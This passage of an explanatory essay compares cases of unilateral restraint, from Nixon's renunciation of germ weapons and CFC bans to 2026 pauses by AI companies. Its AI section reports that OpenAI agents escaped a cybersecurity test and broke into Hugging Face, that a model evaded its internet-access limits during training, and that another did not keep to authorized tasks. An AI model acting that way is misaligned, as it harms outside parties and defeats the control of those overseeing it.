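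Opponents reply that influence of this kind may not last. *Nuclear non-proliferation*, by Sanger and Broad, quotes a warning from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, that Saudi Arabia could nationalize the plant and use it to make a bomb. Matthew Kroenig, a former defence official who also contributed to the Atlantic Council's discussion, supports closer ties with the kingdom but says allowing enrichment there would be a mistake. He notes that the United States has refused enrichment technology even to friends such as South Korea.

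The threat to buy elsewhere is credible for reactors. By July 2024 Saudi Arabia had reportedly approved bidders from China, Russia, France and South Korea, and only the Korean design needed American permission. Cleary reports that American officials already feared in the 1970s that strict terms would drive the Shah of Iran to less scrupulous suppliers, and that his dealings with France and West Germany seemed to confirm this.

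It is much less clear that Russia or China would sell Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. Russia prefers to sell fuel, and neither country is known to have supplied such a plant to a state without nuclear weapons in recent decades. Since 2011 the main nuclear exporters, including both of them, have also treated the Additional Protocol as a normal condition for selling enrichment technology. That condition is no guarantee, because China has stretched the exporters' rules before, in Pakistan. But if Washington had refused to relax its terms, the most likely result was a Russian, Chinese or French reactor running on imported fuel. Westinghouse would have lost an order worth tens of billions of dollars, and Saudi Arabia would not necessarily have come closer to a bomb.

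The earlier negotiations also suggest that buyers care more about financing and delivery than about how strict the terms are. Jordan rejected the American terms and chose Russia's Rosatom in 2013, but dropped the project in 2018 because the two could not agree on financing. It has neither a power reactor nor an enrichment plant. Vietnam got softer terms and has so far bought no American reactor, while the UAE accepted the strictest terms and built four reactors under them. These cases are too few to prove that the standard does not disadvantage the United States.

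Insisting on the standard also carries a risk, because Saudi Arabia has uranium and money and could try to develop centrifuges by itself, with no American engineers on site and without the Additional Protocol. Supporters of the deal are right that refusing it would not remove that possibility. However, the agreement makes an enrichment plant look more acceptable, and other governments have noticed. *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East* (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026) reports that an Iranian official complained of American "discrimination" after the signing. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran that February, partly to end its enrichment.

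Some of the damage can still be avoided. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) argues for accepting the agreement and limiting its dangers. Kroenig hopes the two-year study will conclude that Saudi Arabia can rely on imported fuel. Saudi Arabia would then be roughly where the UAE was in 2008, with a policy of importing fuel but no binding promise to do so.

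## When others did follow: weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and laboratory experiments

Only Taiwan accepted the same terms as the UAE, and few governments copied the other nuclear renunciations. Outside civil nuclear power, the United States has several times given up a weapon or a product and other countries have followed. It renounced biological weapons in 1969, banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1978, withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and promised in 2022 to stop destroying satellites in missile tests. In three of these cases, however, the countries that joined first had little or nothing to give up.

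### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, limit its research to defences such as vaccines, and dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole arsenal of these weapons, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

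None of this depended on what other countries did. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) backed a British draft treaty against biological warfare, which only Canada had supported until then, and said "we hope that other nations will follow suit". The written version, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), assured Americans that their intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

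Issues in Science and Technology notes that the US biological weapons programme had finally produced working weapons, after 25 years, when Nixon ended it. But the United States did not need them, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its officials also worried that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly help poorer enemies.

*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (U.S. Department of State, 1969), the classified order behind the speech, still allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where defence required it. Such an exception is hard to avoid, because scientists need the germ to test a vaccine against it. But it meant outsiders could not tell from the research alone whether the United States had given up germ weapons.

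Canada, Sweden and Britain responded first, stating that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The Soviet Union insisted for more than a year on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, then accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons on 30 March 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that August, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In December the General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as the legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov records. Governments began signing the convention in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's speech.

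Britain had proposed the treaty three months before Nixon spoke, so it didn't result from his example alone. His decision probably made agreement easier, since the United States no longer had an arsenal to protect in the negotiations.

While its diplomats were negotiating, the Soviet government was secretly planning the largest biological weapons programme in history. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union already had a programme based on natural germs. The new one would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics, and much of the work would take place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization.

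### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

On Zilinskas's account, the main Soviet motives for expanding the weapons programme had little to do with the American withdrawal, although the expansion came just after it and looks like exploitation. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the leadership, wanted to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten new drugs but give full support to one new weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was the programme's most influential advocate.

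Ovchinnikov's ally in the military was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare. Some officers in the defence ministry thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened their case. If so, Nixon's example had some effect inside the Soviet government. To justify the new programme, its supporters needed people to believe that American restraint was fake, and Smirnov probably countered that the Americans had merely moved their weapons work into companies and universities. Scientists in the secret laboratories later recalled having to attend KGB briefings where they were told something similar.

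In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert campaign which falsely implied that it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg call this "a horrendous mistake", according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their 2012 book. They think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The Soviet Union also seems to have exploited, on a small scale, documents that the United States declassified in the 1970s, since one of its small bombs closely resembled an American design.

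Openness did not remove the suspicion. American and foreign journalists watched the stocks being destroyed, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. Their leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because an empty building does not show that nobody is doing the same work elsewhere.

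The Americans could not see what the Soviet Union was doing either, because the convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, points out that the convention still has no independent body to check compliance.

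The Soviet Union thus followed Nixon in what it signed, but its laboratories worked on the weapons anyway. They might well have done that work even if the United States had kept its weapons, since the scientific and career motives would have remained and Smirnov would not have needed to argue that the Americans were lying.

### CFCs in spray cans, 1978

CFCs are gases that do not burn or react with other substances near the ground, which made them useful in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift up to the ozone layer and destroy part of it, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, American agencies proposed in October 1976 to phase out CFCs as propellants, and issued the ban in March 1978. It began to take effect that October.

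The ban applied to aerosols, which used half of the CFCs made in the United States in 1977, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. CFCs were easy to give up in aerosols because manufacturers could fill deodorant cans with propane and butane, which were cheaper, or sell pumps and roll-on sticks, and many shoppers had already stopped buying sprays. The agencies also exempted essential uses. CFCs remained legal in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, where no good substitute was ready.

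Unlike Nixon, the American government pressed other countries hard to follow its lead on CFCs. It hosted an international meeting in April 1977, and at another in 1980 it called for "rapid, parallel actions" by every country that produced CFCs, according to the *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* from the EPA, the American environmental regulator. The EPA acknowledged that no country could solve the problem alone, however strict its rules.

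By then Sweden and Norway had banned CFC propellants, and Canada was about to. It is hard to tell who followed whom. Sweden was the first country to announce a ban, on 23 January 1978, according to the science site EarthSky. But the American proposal had been public for fifteen months, and the Swedish ban was not due to start until 30 June 1979, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). All these governments had also read the same research, which pushed them all towards a ban. The Nordic countries had no CFC factories to protect, so they needed little persuasion.

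The European Economic Community, which had several large producers, did much less. In 1980 its nine members agreed to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level and to limit new factories. The cut mostly formalized a fall in sales that had already happened, and existing factories had enough spare capacity for years of growth.

World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. It then rose again as people bought more refrigerators, foams and solvents, and by 1987 it had nearly returned to its peak. The American ban had removed one use of the chemicals and allowed some extra time, but it had not started a general move away from them, even in the United States. The EPA announced in April 1980 that the country intended to freeze all CFC production at the 1979 level, but the Reagan administration dropped the plan. DuPont, the largest producer,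 then wound down most of its research on substitutes.

### From the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol

Treaty negotiations stalled in the mid-1980s because each side proposed what it had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, while the Europeans wanted everyone to limit factory capacity, which would not have burdened them for some time. The Americans seem to have had the weak bargaining position that Hoel predicted for a country that cuts first, since they were asking Europe for a sacrifice and offering in return only one they had already made in 1978. The convention that governments signed in Vienna in March 1985 set no limits.

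Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, Rowland said that "the hole changed everything" because it made governments believe there was a problem. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They agreed to halve their production and imports of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. In March 1989 the European Community went further, agreeing to eliminate CFCs by 2000, as the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer* reported.

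Europe committed itself to deep cuts in CFCs nine and a half years after the American ban, under a treaty that followed a new shock. The treaty took effect only once countries that used at least two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government that refused to join risked losing both suppliers and customers.

The early ban still helped in two ways. It showed that people could manage without CFC sprays, which made it harder for European companies to claim otherwise. It also gave American companies a reason to want rules for everyone, because they had lost half of their home market while their European competitors kept selling propellants, and they expected Congress to tighten the law again. In 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits and said it could have substitutes for the remaining uses ready in about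 five years if regulation guaranteed a market for them.

Governments could also check compliance better for CFCs than for germs. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, most of them reported their output, and scientists could compare the reported total with the amount in the air.

### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

President George H. W. Bush got the quickest response. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same and named the types of weapon he had in mind, but said the American withdrawals would start at once.

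President Gorbachev answered eight days later, on 5 October. He said the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and remove tactical weapons from its ships and submarines. He added a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Bush had not asked for. Britain also removed tactical weapons from its ships. In January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed Gorbachev's promises for Russia and extended them, and by May all the Soviet tactical warheads in the other former republics had gone to Russia.

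Both sides were reacting to the same crisis in the Soviet Union. Five weeks before Bush's speech, hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the country was falling apart. Thousands of small, portable nuclear weapons were spread across republics that might soon be independent. Washington wanted these weapons secured, and Moscow was just as keen to get them back and had already removed some from the most restless regions. The American weapons had also lost much of their purpose, because many of the short-range missiles and shells in West Germany could only have hit East Germany, and the two countries had since reunified.

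Even so, the Soviet Union seems to have followed the American lead. Gorbachev matched the American list almost item by item. Fear of losing control of warheads in Ukraine would explain why he brought them home, but not, by itself, why he took weapons off ships based in Russian ports. Bush's offer also helped Gorbachev at home, because he could tell his generals that the Americans were disarming too. The situation was probably close to what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

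The speed depended on doing without a treaty. The two countries had just signed an agreement on long-range missiles, with detailed inspections, after nine years of talks. A treaty on tactical warheads would have been even harder to write because they are small and easy to hide, and Bush and his advisers did not think they had another nine years.

The pledges were not legally binding, and nobody could fully check whether either country kept them. Even the size of the original Soviet stock was uncertain, with outside estimates ranging from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000. The United States reported in July 1992 that its own withdrawals were complete. American officials later said that Russia had not finished carrying out its promises, and they estimated that it still had between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads three decades later. In 2023 Russia announced that it was placing tactical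 nuclear weapons in Belarus, one of the republics it had removed them from in 1992.

Most of the weapons that the two presidents named did leave service, however, whereas the Soviet Union did not keep its promise on biological weapons. Both cases involved the same rivals and no inspections, and in both the United States acted first, without conditions. But in 1991 the Soviet leadership itself wanted to get rid of the weapons the presidents had named.

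### Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile. The explosion left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their capsules. The following April Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. She asked other countries to make the same promise, to establish a norm.

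Canada joined within a month, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by early October. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on governments to make the commitment. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had done so, including the United States and all 27 members of the European Union.

Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile.

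| Country | Destructive tests or strikes | Position on the pledge, end of 2023 | Vote on the UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1985, 2008 | Made it first | For |
| China | 2007 | Not joined | Against |
| India | 2019 | Not joined | Abstained |
| Russia | 2021 | Not joined | Against |

None of the 36 followers had therefore shown that it could do what it was giving up. A few could probably develop the ability. Japan's navy has interceptors from the same family as the one the United States used in 2008, and France has the rockets and the engineers. A promise from such countries has some value, since it may keep the number of testing states at four, but it doesn't require them to end an existing programme.

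The United States gave up little as well. It had shown twice that it could hit a satellite, it kept the missiles, and it can still test them by aiming at a point in empty space. It also has more satellites than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. Russia and China objected that the pledge does not restrict the weapons themselves. Since 2008 they have promoted their own treaty, which would ban weapons in orbit. The United States rejects it, partly because it would not cover ground-based missiles. As with CFCs in 1985, each side favours the rule that would restrict it least.

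The promise not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests is the easiest of the four to check. Such a test scatters thousands of fragments that radars in several countries can track for years, and no government could explain them away. Being easy to check has not been enough to persuade the other three testing states to join, but it would make a violation embarrassing. If enough governments treat these tests as disgraceful, Russia or China may avoid them without promising anything. A long gap between tests would be weak evidence of that, because all four countries had gone years without one before.

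### What experiments on leading by example have found

Unlike historical cases, laboratory experiments can show what followers would do without a leader, because the same people can play the same game with and without one.

*The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2003), by Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden, describes a game that resembles pollution. Each participant divided a budget between two investments. One had no effect on anyone else, while the other paid the investor more but imposed a cost on everyone in the group. Someone who cared only about money would choose the harmful investment, leaving the group as a whole worse off. In some rounds everyone chose at the same time, and in others one member chose first and the rest saw that choice before making their own. Followers put on average 13 percent less into the harmful investment when a leader had set a good example.

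That response is modest, but it adds to the first person's cut, whereas in Hoel's model others offset part of it. Suppose five people each put 10 tokens into the harmful investment, and one of them stops. If the other four each cut 13 percent in response, they remove another 5.2 tokens, so the total falls by 15.2. With only one follower it would fall by 11.3, so having more followers makes the total cut larger, while in Hoel's model it would offset more of the cut.

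In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) studied a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it. Members of four-person groups could put tokens into a common pot, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 on each token, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Letting one member contribute first raised the group's contributions. Followers gave more when the leader gave more, but on average they gave less than the leader.

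Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so a leader who contributes more than a follower earns less by exactly the difference. If followers contribute enough in response, the leader can still earn more than if nobody contributed.

| Leader gives | Each of three followers gives | Pot | Each member receives | Leader's net gain | Follower's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 62 | 24.8 | +4.8 | +10.8 |
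| 20 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| 20 | 6 | 38 | 15.2 | −4.8 | +9.2 |

The contributions here are only illustrative. With these payoffs, the leader at least breaks even if each follower gives at least half as much as the leader. The followers come out ahead in every row, so everyone would rather somebody else led. When groups could choose to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, even though groups with leaders earned much more.

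Contributions rose most when the leader also had the power to exclude members from the group. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly, but the anti-satellite pledge has no comparable measure.

Another experiment tested why people follow. In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (2007), Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund put people in pairs. Every unit that either person gave returned 0, 0.75 or 1.5 units to each of them, with equal chances. If both know that the return is 0.75, neither should give, because the giver gets back less than one unit. If only the leader knows the return, a follower who sees the leader give can rule out zero. The two remaining returns average 1.125, which is more than the unit given, so the follower should give too. The leader can foresee this and should therefore give even when the return is 0.75, because the two units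 together return 1.5 to the leader.

People behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Followers copied informed leaders, and both players earned more than when they chose at the same time. When both knew the return, going first made no real difference. Potters and colleagues concluded that leaders succeeded in their game by conveying information, and that reciprocity contributed little. Güth and colleagues did find that leading had an effect when everyone knew the payoffs, so information can't be the whole explanation, but it may be the more dependable one.

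The ozone case fits this finding fairly well. In 1978 every government had access to the same research on CFCs, so other governments learned little about the danger from the American ban and more about the cost of replacing CFCs in sprays. Germany's solar subsidies likewise spread a cheaper technology to countries that had no interest in following an example.

These experiments leave out much of what governments face. The participants, often students, play for small sums, can see exactly what the leader has done, and cannot cheat. They also start as equals, while in all four historical cases the leader was a superpower that could reward or punish the followers in other ways.

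### When an example finds followers

Comparing the four cases suggests several conditions under which restraint is likely to spread.

| Case | Value of what the United States gave up | Could others see that it had stopped? | Did the main rival also want out? | Substitute | What the main rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low, given its nuclear weapons | Partly | No | Nuclear weapons | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
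| CFC sprays | Low | Yes | No, until the ozone hole | Other propellants; nothing yet for refrigerators | Made a small cut, then joined a treaty nine years later |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Low | Mostly | Yes | Long-range missiles and conventional weapons | Reciprocated in eight days |
| Destructive satellite tests | Low | Yes | No | Tests without a target | Had not joined by the end of 2023 |

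*Low value to the one giving it up* applies to every row. It helps to explain why the United States acted at all, but not why some rivals followed and others did not. It may even weaken the example the United States set, because there is little sacrifice to reciprocate. Low value matters more among the countries deciding whether to follow. Canada, Sweden and New Zealand joined quickly because they had almost nothing to give up.

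*A visible act* of restraint helps a rival that would like to hold back but fears being alone. The Soviet government could learn that American ships no longer carried nuclear weapons, but its officers could never be sure that the United States had stopped its biological weapons work. Seeing the first actor's restraint makes it safer for a rival to follow, but the rival can more easily pretend to follow if nobody can check what it does. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no way to check, so a country's signature was little assurance that it had complied.

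The rival's own wish to stop best separates the quick success of 1991 from the other three cases, though four cases are too few to prove that this condition is decisive. It also limits how much credit the first actor deserves. If the rival was already looking for a way to stop, the example mainly affects when it stops and how much it gives up. That influence still mattered a great deal in 1991, because a few months later there was no Soviet government left to give the order.

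*An available substitute* makes following easier for every country, including those that do not care about the first actor's reasons. The substitute has to suit the follower's needs. Propane replaced CFCs in French deodorants as easily as in American ones, but it could not safely replace them in most refrigerators at the time, so the cuts went no further until chemists had something better. A substitute can also be another dangerous technology. The United States could give up biological weapons and nuclear artillery because it kept thousands of larger nuclear weapons, and a country without those would have found it much harder to follow.

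## AI companies that slowed down alone in 2026

An AI company that holds back a new model gives up much more than the United States did when Nixon renounced germ weapons, which the country hardly needed. Customers quickly move to whichever model is best. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Yet in 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, delayed frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) at least five times between them. No competitor had promised to do the same in any of these cases.

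Many people in the industry doubted that one company could slow down alone. In July, more than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). They also acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which contained no request for either company to stop first.

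### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied more capable models to stronger safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If it does have a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. That wording comes from a reader's comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario.

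The change follows from a fear that rivals will exploit a company's restraint. If a company with no lead stops, its customers can switch to a rival within weeks, and the rival builds the next frontier model instead. The danger stays about the same, but the more cautious company has less influence over it. A company can pause without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts, so one that is three months ahead of its nearest rival can wait up to three months.

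Unlike a conditional commitment, Anthropic's February policy gives rivals no reason to slow down. A rival that catches up releases Anthropic from its duty to wait, so the duty is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third, but it released a third-level model in May 2025 without fully defining the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated. These revisions gave rivals reason to doubt that Anthropic's restraint would last.

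### Five delays between April and November

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos | About two months | Too risky for the public | OpenAI and Google later restricted their own cyber tools |
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training | Two weeks, and slightly longer for its largest planned run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Anthropic released models that refused fewer requests |
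| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date when announced | A model got onto the internet without permission | Google launched the first Gemini 4 model |
| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Safety concerns | Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | OpenAI proposed shared limits but announced no matching delay |

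In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, the first model it had publicly judged too risky for general release (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 passes high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model (The Next Web, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*). Waiting did not visibly hurt the business. Sales from April to June reached $11.6 billion, nearly 15 times the figure a year earlier (CNA, *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*).

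Anthropic's rivals later released their own models in a similar way. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with safeguards so cautious that the company warned users their legitimate work might be blocked. In November Google reserved a cybersecurity version of one of its Gemini models for trusted defenders. Both companies may have followed Anthropic, but any company whose model can break into computers has its own reasons to be careful about who uses it.

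OpenAI's first pause followed an attack in July, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The pause lasted two weeks and covered models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

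Anthropic was by then loosening its own safeguards. At the start of September it released versions of Fable and Mythos that it said would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). For some users, interruptions over cybersecurity would fall by about 60 percent. Anthropic was responding to complaints about its earlier release, so it would probably have made these changes even without OpenAI's pause.

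On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, the start of recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do once they were more capable. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

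Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. The company said its call for a slower pace mainly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

Meanwhile, OpenAI paused work again after one of its models evaded the limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI halted that run, and by 25 September it had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

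The most plausible case of exploitation among the companies comes from these weeks, and Anthropic gained from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought in the autumn that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* he expected it to lift Anthropic's sales at least until OpenAI's next release. Anthropic did not plan this, since Opus 5.5 came out before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. But a stronger OpenAI model in October would probably have taken some of those sales.

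### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes him as writing, "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied." Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing went on.

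Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and make them behave more reliably, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The 100 are about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, though they include some senior technical leaders.

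Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At that rate, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago.

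The cost in sales depends on how good the delayed model would have been. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million, plus the business of any customers who left for good.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The aim is to let people examine a model before it contributes to the next one. He suggested that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

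The wait matters little while new models take a long time to build. If each takes six months and work on the next one stops completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it by almost half, and a 60-day wait would triple it. The rule therefore mostly slows fast recursive self-improvement. The actual delays would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

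OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposals matched Amodei's, but Lotz does not mention a similar delay in OpenAI's training.

### Safety delays and disappointing models

Companies also delay models for reasons unrelated to danger. In 2024 Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then quietly removed the date. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives two explanations. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all disappointed with recent large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis said instead that Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out well, and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller model that cost much less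 to run. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is holding back a model because it is too weak, too expensive or too dangerous.

An earlier safety delay, in February 2025, was easier to identify. Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei held the model back for almost a week of tests while competitors were rushing out their own, and released it when it proved less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, reports that he found the decision painful.

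The safety explanation for Mythos is convincing because Anthropic sold a model of the same class once it had safeguards it considered adequate. OpenAI's August and September pauses each followed a specific incident that embarrassed the company. Its reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. A model that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product, so OpenAI might have withheld it for commercial reasons alone.

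Disappointing results cannot explain the delay in Anthropic's pretraining, because no model existed yet. Late chips or an unfinished design could cause a similar delay, though nothing Anthropic has published suggests either. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and gave protection against theft as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. This was probably the same delay at an earlier stage.

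### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of why others might follow Anthropic a "race to the top". Competition can push companies to cut corners on safety, but he thinks it can also push them to improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says a race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

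Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press. If he is right, a rival that refuses to follow Anthropic loses good researchers, so it has a reason to follow even if it doesn't admire Anthropic or believe its warnings. In the payoff tables, this lowers the rival's payoff from carrying on.

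Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy is the best evidence for the theory that when one company restrains itself, others follow. Other leading companies later published their own versions. But the document they copied took little effort to write, and Anthropic later weakened the part that would have required the most sacrifice.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In his review of the second essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to build superintelligence while also drawing them towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it, though this might still lead them to adopt it.

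### How far companies carried out the evaluator pledge

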